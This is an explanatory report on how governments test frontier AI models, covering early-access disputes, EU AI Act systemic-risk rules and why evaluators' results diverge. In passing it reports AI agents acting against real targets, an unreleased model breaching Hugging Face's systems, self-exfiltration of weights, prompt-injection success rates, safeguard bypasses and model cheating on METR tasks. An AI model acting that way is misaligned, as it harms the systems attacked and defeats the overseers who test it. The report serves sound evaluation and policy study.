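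On 11 October, the Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request and that developers could again give UK AISI early access. Reuters could not get an immediate response from representatives of Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said publicly that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

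Narayan's statement is the best evidence that access had improved, because a named minister made it. But the only model he named came from Google, which Politico's report had not mentioned. He did not say that UK AISI had Mythos 5.1. After talks with the US, he was confident that Britain would be able to test the newest models, but he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

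### ENISA's wait for Mythos 5

The EU's agency, ENISA, waited longer. Anthropic previewed the first Mythos in April and offered ENISA access in late May, after the EU lobbied for it. The two sides then spent months negotiating the type and extent of access. The US export controls in June complicated the talks, and foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain even after Washington eased the controls, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

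On 10 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier, but the Commission said ENISA would not have access to it. ENISA could therefore study a dangerous model that some organisations already used, but could not determine how much more the latest version could do. The Commission negotiated for this access, although EU law gives it a right to demand access to some models.

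### Who should see a dangerous model first?

The American argument for testing first is that defenders benefit from a head start, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful to attackers and defenders alike. In the executive order, Trump told agencies to prioritise the defence of government networks within 30 days and to set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching flaws, with help from industry. If US officials test a model early, they can direct that work at the flaws the model finds. Each additional tester also adds some risk of theft or accident. For example, AI agents acted against real targets during UK AISI's 2026 cyber test.

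Some Americans may also object to foreign institutes having much influence. Keegan McBride, an analyst at the Tony Blair Institute, argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

The security argument supports a short delay. It is a weaker reason to exclude an ally once American companies have the model, because by then the allied government is less prepared than private firms in the United States. US officials may need to know how well the ally protects its computers, but they could address that by setting security conditions and approving testers who meet them.

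In a statement about Mythos 5.1, the British government answered that "these risks do not stop at national borders". If criminals obtained a model like Mythos, the government would have to warn British hospitals without having measured what the model could do, whereas it based its advice about Astra on UK AISI's results.

A summary from Washington would only partly help. According to CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, governments do not want to rely on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. If the NSA told an ally that a model was below its threshold, the ally could not check the tests or whether the threshold suited its own, perhaps older, computer systems. Minval Politika reported a related complaint from the European Commission, which called security a shared problem and said the June controls should not discriminate against partners.

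Other institutes asked for less than full access. Delegates from several countries met in Seoul after the June restrictions and called on the US government to share relevant information before taking similar steps again, according to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026). Advance warning would let them prepare to lose access to a model, but would not let them test it.

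Shutting out foreign evaluators may hurt Americans too. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. The NSA's capacity is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it makes up the difference. Either way, a second team may notice flaws in a model's safeguards that the first missed, and those flaws threaten American users as well.

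Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law requiring it would have done little about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not offer the model in Britain.

### The American AI Security Act

A bill in Congress would make testing mandatory in the United States, with the NSA as the evaluator. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026. Developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access before a first release and before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans, according to MeriTalk. The review would go beyond the cyber capabilities in Trump's order, covering help with chemical, biological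 or radiological weapons as well as serious cyber threats.

The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could get 30 more. After that, the developer could generally release the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. The agency's finding would therefore be a threshold ruling with the force of law, which no American evaluator can make now. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. That would protect companies from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could reach the public because the NSA was short of staff.

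The Atlantic Council's analysis of the Fable 5 shutdown recommends instead that CAISI evaluate models and that the Commerce Department's export control bureau be allowed to restrict one only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. The criteria would be public. A foreign government could then read the standard and compare CAISI's conclusion with its own evaluator's. An NSA review is likely to be classified, so an ally might learn only that the model was on sale.

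The bill, as MeriTalk describes it, does not give foreign evaluators a role in the review. A developer could still invite UK AISI to test a model while the NSA was testing it, and the White House could still ask the developer not to. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

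## When can a government rule on a model built abroad?

The European Union can already require a developer to let a public body test its model, a power that some members of Congress want for the United States. Under the AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market has duties to the European Commission wherever the company is based, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, have the EU AI Office test the model, fine the company, and require it to withdraw the model from the EU market. But it has no express power to stop a company from training a model in another country, and the Act may not cover a model that never reaches the EU market.

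### How the Act reaches a foreign developer

The Act places its duties on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 2, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market even if they are established elsewhere. Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially for the first time for distribution or use in the EU, even free of charge. According to the European Commission, publishing a model's weights can count. So an American company that sells a model to a bank in Frankfurt is a provider under the Act, and a Chinese company that publishes weights for Europeans to download may be one too.

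The EU therefore claims authority over these models as a market country. It claims wider authority over AI systems, which combine a model with other components such as a user interface. The Act covers a foreign company that provides or uses an AI system if the system's output is for use in the EU, even if the company has never sold the system there. Article 2 has no equivalent rule for models, so the EU cannot apply its model rules to a foreign developer merely because the model could cause harm in Europe.

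Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there. This gives the AI Office a contact inside the EU. But the representative may be an outside firm that has no copy of the model, in which case only the provider can give the AI Office access for testing. Providers of some open-source models don't need a representative, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

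### Which models are in the systemic-risk class?

The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, in the Commission's official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, classes a model as having systemic risk in either of two cases. The model can have "high impact capabilities", which evaluators measure with benchmarks and other technical tools, or the Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as additions or multiplications).

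A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations from two figures that a developer can know before training starts:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the 6.

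| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens passes the limit at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would pass it with about 24 trillion tokens.

The Commission also counts the operations that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. It does not count the training of the model that generated the data. Suppose that 5 trillion of the smaller model's 15 trillion tokens came from the larger model and remained private. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating those 5 trillion tokens took 2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion, or 4 × 10^24 operations. Adding this to the original 6.3 × 10^24 brings the smaller model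 to 1.03 × 10^25, just above the limit.

The AI Office can apply the compute test without running the model, so the test suits a regulator that has no access to a foreign laboratory. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, because a developer with better algorithms can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

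The class also covers some models that another company has modified. If a European company adapts a foreign model, the Commission treats the company as the provider of the modified version only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original training compute for the modification is an indication of such a change. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far more than most companies use to adapt a model.

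### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high impact capabilities, or of learning that it will (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52 Procedure*). Developers plan large training runs well in advance, and the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. An American developer that intends to sell in Europe may therefore have to notify the Commission before its model exists. This gives the EU earlier warning than a rule that applied only at the point of sale would.

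The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, for example by submitting evidence that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider generally cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a well-protected model still presents systemic risk, though at an acceptable level. The extra duties apply while the Commission reviews the argument and end only if the Commission accepts it.

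The Commission can also designate a model as belonging to the class when it discovers one that the provider should have reported. It can do the same for a model below the compute threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. This could cover a small but very capable model that a developer trained with little compute on a larger model's output. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning under Article 90 from the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

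A provider whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. It must give detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again, and by then it may have replaced the model.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models in the class, while protecting trade secrets. Press and legal reports on the Act's enforcement in 2026 describe no designation under this article. An unofficial page that claims one is not good evidence without a published Commission decision. Such claims can also come from confusing the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *When A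 Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, because its search function had far more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. That decision did not classify any of OpenAI's models under the AI Act.

A model above 10^25 operations enters the class automatically, so the class may have members even without any designations. Most developers of the largest models would have no reason to wait for a decision.

### What does being in the class mean?

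A model's entry into the class does not establish that it has crossed its developer's own danger threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity depends on specific hacking abilities, while the EU's class depends on how a model compares with the most advanced models or how much compute went into it, so a model can be in the class and be poor at hacking. OpenAI could therefore notify the Commission of a new model and continue training it without breaking its promise to halt at Critical. That promise would not take effect if the Commission designated the model either, because OpenAI has reserved the decision about Critical for itself.

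Companies can sell models in the class if they meet the extra duties in Article 55. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU from the model's development, sale or use, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model as serious incidents, including when a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's control.

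Under these rules, the developer tests its model and draws the first conclusion about it, and the AI Office checks the work. Most large developers show that they comply by using the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide written by independent experts. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report on the Act's enforcement. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) named Meta as the most prominent developer that had not signed. A company outside the code has to convince the Commission that its alternative way of complying is adequate.

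A developer's own thresholds could gain some legal weight under the EU AI Act. Suppose a company cites its published safety framework as evidence that it manages systemic risk, then breaks the framework's promise to stop when a model crosses a threshold. The AI Office could use the broken promise as evidence that the company had failed in its duty to assess and reduce risk. It would still have to show a breach of the Act, because the promise itself is not EU law.

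### Testing, restrictions and fines

The AI Office usually starts by requesting documents from the provider, such as test records, which Article 91 lets the Commission require. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires it to consult the Board, which represents the EU's member states, before evaluating a model. The Commission can then request access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or other suitable technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

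Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can demand access in this way. But UK AISI has tested models with their safeguards switched off, and Article 92 does not mention such versions. The AI Office could argue that a version without refusals is an "appropriate technical means" of investigating risk. A developer might reply that customers in the EU never receive that version and that sharing it would create a new security risk. The AI Office has the stronger argument when it is investigating the model's capabilities, because an attacker may get around the refusals or steal the weights.

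After an evaluation, the Commission can act under Article 93, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. If the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply may have to pay a fine.

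This part of the Act comes closest to a threshold ruling. A public evaluator tests the model and concludes that it is too dangerous in its present form, and the developer must respond by law. But the Commission applies the EU's own standard, so it could restrict a model that OpenAI had rated below its Critical threshold, or allow the sale of one rated above it if it judged the safeguards good enough.

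The Commission and the provider can also settle. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, which can offer commitments to deal with the risk. For instance, it might promise to limit a model to vetted customers in Europe until it had improved the safeguards. The Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often change their conduct to end an investigation.

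The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, for example by breaking the Act's rules, withholding information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested measure.

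These powers are slow compared with the pace of releases. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a developer launches a general-purpose model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after it declared the model Critical. In that time, the AI Office could hardly have consulted the Board, requested access, given OpenAI a reasonable deadline and tested the model. Its best chance of influencing a launch is to start talking to the developer soon after the first notification, and the Commission encourages developers to cooperate informally while still training a model.

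### What has the AI Office done since August 2026?

The duties on providers began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year the AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues", informal discussions about how they assess and reduce risk. The Commission still calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. When enforcement began, the Commission opened a secure channel for whistleblowers. It had also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise on model testing and other matters, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

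The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, had a close view of the process and dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

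Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Commission. In one set, the Commission asked about safety and security, including independent external evaluations of models and how developers monitor a model after release. It has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies for summaries of their training data and details of how they comply with copyright law. These companies had not published such summaries or taken part in the informal dialogues.

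In October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq, however, links the figure of 30 to copyright, so it is unclear how many companies received the safety questions. A request for information does not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

It is also unclear whether recipients had to comply with the requests. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information", while Mondaq calls them legally binding. Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company can decline to answer a "simple" request. For general-purpose models, however, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91. If the August requests relied on Article 91, as Mondaq says, a developer that ignored them would have risked a fine.

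Public accounts up to early December 2026 describe no AI Office evaluation of a model under Article 92, and no market restriction or fine. The Commission may be following the pattern it set with the Digital Services Act. According to Christoph, it opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect for the largest platforms in 2023, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year. The AI Office also probably has too few staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Few outside experts are qualified to test frontier models, so the Commission cannot easily fill the gap by hiring.

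So far, the EU has used its legal power to question developers, while UK AISI has published results from tests that developers allowed voluntarily. ENISA received Mythos 5 after the AI Office's powers had begun, but there is no public evidence that the Commission used those powers to get the model.

### Which models might escape?

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The later deadline can also cover new releases, because the Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. A company could release a much improved version in late 2026 and still have until August 2027 if it had sold an earlier version from that run in the EU before the 2025 cutoff. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the later deadline applies, since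 developers rarely disclose which pre-training run a product came from.

Models that a company uses only internally are a harder case. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the Act also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. But the Commission considers that internal use can amount to placing a model on the market, at least if the model is essential to a product or service for others in the EU or affects the rights of people there. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

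An American company might use an unreleased model in California to help train its next one. The company could argue that it has supplied nothing to anyone in Europe and that the model is still in development. The AI Office could answer that the model is essential to a service the company sells in the EU, particularly if the model also monitors or maintains that service. This argument is weaker if the company uses the model only for research on future products. The Commission's view that all versions from one pre-training run are the same model might help the AI Office in some cases, because an unreleased version could come from the same run as a product already on sale. But that would be an ambitious use of a rule the Commission adopted to give developers legal certainty.

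This uncertainty affects some of the most dangerous situations. For example, the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face's systems was unreleased. The Act obliges providers to assess risks from development, but that duty is of little use to the AI Office if the developer can show that the model has not entered the EU market and will not enter it.

A developer that withholds a finished model from the EU has an even stronger argument that the Act does not apply. Anthropic could clearly argue this for Mythos 5.1, which it released only to organisations in the United States. The EU's most severe sanction, withdrawal of a model from the European market, has a similar result. European customers lose the model, but the company can keep using it elsewhere and people in other countries can still misuse it against European targets. Withdrawal would achieve even less for a model with public weights,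 because anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep it.

The home government could also forbid the developer to give the AI Office access to a model. If the AI Office had requested access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 while the US export controls of June 2026 covered them, Anthropic would have risked breaking American law by complying. Article 92 contains no exception for this. Anthropic could have argued that it was not at fault because its own government had left it no choice. The Commission could have replied that the refusal was intentional, which is enough for a fine under Article 101, and that a company that cannot meet the EU market's conditions should leave it.

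If the United States banned all foreign use of a model, the dispute would probably be less urgent, since the developer would have to stop serving European customers as well. The conflict would be sharper if the United States allowed sales to Europe but prohibited European officials from testing the model. The White House's reported request about UK AISI was similar, but a developer that followed a request rather than a legal prohibition would find it harder to tell the Commission that it had no choice.

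A compromise may be possible because the Commission can appoint independent experts. It could choose American specialists to test the model in the United States and send only their conclusions to Brussels. That would avoid giving foreign officials direct access, although the US government might still restrict what the experts could report. If it did, the AI Office would have to rely on the developer's documents or ask the company to withdraw a model the office hadn't tested.

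### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies more broadly to foreign companies. Article 4 covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, even if the developer has not placed the model on the market there. But the Act's safety duties cover fewer models. Article 32 applies them to systems above a compute threshold, which the government has set by decree at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example above would be in the EU's class but below the Korean threshold.

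Companies above the Korean threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local agent, much as they must in the EU. The minister can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), too little to deter a frontier developer, so South Korea's influence depends more on whether the company wants to keep its Korean customers and the government's goodwill.

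China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there, so the measures do not cover an American laboratory's internal models. Article 17 requires a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The measures mainly regulate content, including political content, and set no threshold for abilities such as hacking or weapons design. If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, Article 20 allows the internet regulator to have other bodies take technical measures against it, which in practice can mean blocking it. China can therefore keep a foreign model from its public without testing it or obtaining anything from the developer.

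## Do evaluators in different countries reach different findings on the same model?

Evaluators in different countries can get different scores for the same model, sometimes on the same test. In late 2024, American and British testers reached opposite conclusions when they compared a new model's hacking skills with those of existing models. But no two governments appear to have publicly contradicted each other over whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

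Evaluators can disagree because they have different access to the model, use different methods or hold different standards of risk, or they can disagree by chance. Most of the public evidence is about methods. Much of it comes from three joint exercises by the Network, a ten-member group of government AI testing bodies founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and since renamed.

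### Settings and prompts

In October and November 2024, CAISI, UK AISI and Singapore's institute tested Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had published the model's weights, so access was not an issue. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the institutes chose some tests they knew were too easy for the best models, because they wanted to compare testing methods, not to learn about Llama.

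One of the tests, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and CAISI and Singapore used the same eight examples. CAISI measured a score of 96.4%, but Singapore measured 89.9%. The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. UK AISI's was 94.8%. If there had been a threshold at 90%, these differences in testing would have led Singapore to report at first that the model was below it.

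The institutes deliberately varied their prompts on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes some questions with no answer. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| CAISI | None | Yes | Detailed, refined for this test | 82.7 |

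CAISI's and UK AISI's scores differ by more than nine points, and both evaluators reported margins of error below half a point, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Neither score is wrong, but UK AISI's is closer to what a casual user would get and CAISI's to what a determined user could get. CAISI's higher score is more relevant to a danger threshold, because an attacker would also work on the prompts.

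### Languages and judges

The Network's next exercise, which it presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. Members translated prompts into nine languages and gave both the translations and the English originals to two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, private information or copyright violations, and others were designed to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Overall results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English.

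But the gap was much larger for prompt injection, an attack that puts text into a model's input to override its instructions. Japan's institute found that these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% and 23% of the time. A British institute testing the first model in English could therefore correctly report that most injections fail, while a Japanese institute testing it in Japanese could correctly report that most succeed.

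Language also affected the grading. The Network used another language model as a judge, and people checked its grades. The judge's grades differed from theirs on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 6.7% in Korean. Many of its errors made the models look safer than they were. For example, Japan's annotators found 81 unacceptable answers among 400 from one model. The judge had passed 40 of those 81 and had not rejected any answer that the annotators accepted. In a French test, the model was supposed to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It refused to share the password but revealed it by adding that it was not "Delta012", and the judge graded the answer as keeping the secret.

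Human graders disagree too. A French annotator and an English one read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French annotator thought the answer they read was detailed enough to act on. In Korea, four reviewers sometimes disagreed significantly, and a reviewer occasionally changed a grade on a second reading. Still, Vij and colleagues attributed more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to differences in what the models wrote.

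### Agents, tools and repeated attempts

The third exercise, from July 2025, tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute ran the cybersecurity tests on two open models, called Model E and Model F. They used two public sets of hacking challenges, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). They began with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task, then changed one setting at a time.

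*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) found that the choice of test made the biggest difference. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but 10.5% on Cybench, and Model F succeeded in 56.5% on Intercode but 8.2% on Cybench. Two institutes might therefore have disagreed about whether either model was a fairly capable hacker or a poor one if one had used only Intercode and the other only Cybench.

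Other choices mattered less. Rewording the prompt had no significant effect, unlike on SQuAD 2.0, where the differences were large. Removing one of the agents' tools had no significant effect either, because the models usually found a way around the loss, for example by running operating system commands from inside a Python program. Doubling the text a model could process on each task, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, led to almost no additional successes. Seah and colleagues warned that a more capable model might make better use of a larger token budget. A setting that made no difference to an older model may therefore still affect a newer model's results.

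When the testers raised temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's performance changed little. Model F had other settings that limited its randomness, which may explain the difference. The published list of key findings and UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, both swap the two models, but the detailed results support the version in which Model E declined.

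Repeated attempts at the same task often gave different outcomes. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did the same on 39. An institute that made only one attempt could easily have concluded that a model could not do something it does half the time. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

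Some failures were due more to the test than to the model. One Intercode task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. A better agent could probably have worked around many of these problems, but they may have made both models look less capable than they were.

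Singapore led a separate set of tests, in nine languages, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The judges did worse than in the earlier exercise, although the tasks and models were different. On average, one judge disagreed with human graders on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. Some disagreements arose when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People usually counted that as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

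A model can also look safe because it lacks the ability to complete a harmful task. Canadian testers found that agents working in Farsi often carried out only part of a harmful task that they completed in English. The testers concluded that the agents had more trouble using their tools in Farsi, and expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved.

### The US–UK tests of 2024

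In their joint testing in late 2024, CAISI (then called US AISI) and UK AISI ran different tests on the same two unreleased models. Each institute compared the new models with several existing ones to put the results in context.

The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI found that it solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the older models. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. On those at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, Sonnet solved 36% and the best older model 29%. The two sets of results therefore suggested opposite rankings, but the American gap amounts to one challenge, and their joint report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

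The results were reversed for OpenAI's o1 the following month. In CAISI's tests, o1 solved 45% of the challenges and the best reference model solved 35%. In UK AISI's tests, o1 scored 79% on the easier "technical non-expert" challenges, behind the best reference model at 90%, and the two tied at 46% on the apprentice level. The institutes counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. CAISI also published o1's average success rate for a single attempt, which was 35%, so changing the scoring rule alone lowered the result by ten points.

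The institutes did agree that testers could routinely get around Sonnet's safeguards and that the model was better than the older ones at software tasks. Their biology findings can't be compared publicly because UK AISI withheld its results.

The two institutes' findings on hacking could both be correct, because a model can do better on one set of challenges than on another. The two governments also did not reach conflicting conclusions about a release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) stated that their results on o1 should not be taken as an indication that any system was safe or appropriate to release.

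### Has a conflict over a threshold become public?

Since then, governments have published a good deal about individual models but little that allows a direct comparison of their findings. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and estimated it was about eight months behind the frontier. If UK AISI were to estimate four months instead, the two institutes would disagree about how quickly China is catching up, but they could still agree about whether the model had crossed a threshold for hacking or biological weapons.

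In June 2026, Singapore and South Korea published a joint test of whether AI agents would leak private data by mistake during 12 routine office and web tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. According to *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a main aim was to improve testing methods. The two countries' institutes were not deciding whether a model had a dangerous capability.

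The closest thing to a public conflict between governments in 2026 was the US restriction of Anthropic's Fable 5, which UK AISI had helped to test. The US government published no technical finding to compare with the British tests. UK AISI's disagreement over GPT-6 Astra was with OpenAI, not with another government.

The lack of public conflict is weak evidence that governments agree, because institutes keep many results secret. Two institutes could have reached opposite conclusions about whether a model crossed a threshold without anyone outside knowing.

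### How often would two institutes disagree by chance?

Suppose that a model counts as having crossed a threshold if it completes a hacking task in at least 3 of 10 attempts. The model's true success rate is 30%, and two institutes test it in exactly the same way. The probability that an institute sees fewer than three successes is the sum of the probabilities of zero, one and two successes:

0.7^10 + (10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9) + (45 × 0.3^2 × 0.7^8) = 0.0282 + 0.1211 + 0.2335 = 0.3828

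The 10 and the 45 are the numbers of ways to choose which one or two of the ten attempts succeed. Each institute therefore has a 38% chance of finding that the model has not crossed the threshold and a 62% chance of finding that it has. They disagree if one institute gets each result, and either institute could be the one that finds a crossing:

2 × 0.617 × 0.383 = 0.47

So two careful institutes testing the same model with the same method would disagree 47% of the time. With three, the chance of any disagreement rises to 71%.

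More attempts help if the model's true success rate is far from the threshold. In the table, the threshold is always a 30% success rate, so a model reaches it with at least 3 successes in 10 attempts or 30 in 100.

| True success rate | Attempts | Chance that an institute finds a crossing | Chance that two institutes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 32% | 44% |
| 20% | 100 | 1% | 2% |
| 30% | 10 | 62% | 47% |
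| 30% | 100 | 54% | 50% |
| 50% | 10 | 95% | 10% |
| 50% | 100 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

For a model exactly at the threshold, 100 attempts are no better than 10, because each institute still has a roughly even chance of finding that the model crossed it. The institutes could combine their attempts and publish one result. That would prevent a public disagreement, but the result could still be wrong. They could also agree in advance to treat scores near the threshold as undecided, but then someone would have to decide whether the developer should pause in the meantime.

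The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. The formula that CAISI and UK AISI used for o1 gives a standard error of about eight percentage points for a score of 45% on 40 tasks. o1 could easily have scored 37% or 53% on another 40 tasks of the same kind, even if it had performed just as consistently on each one.

### How should evaluators count cheating?

Evaluators can also get different results from the same set of runs. METR often describes a model's abilities by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

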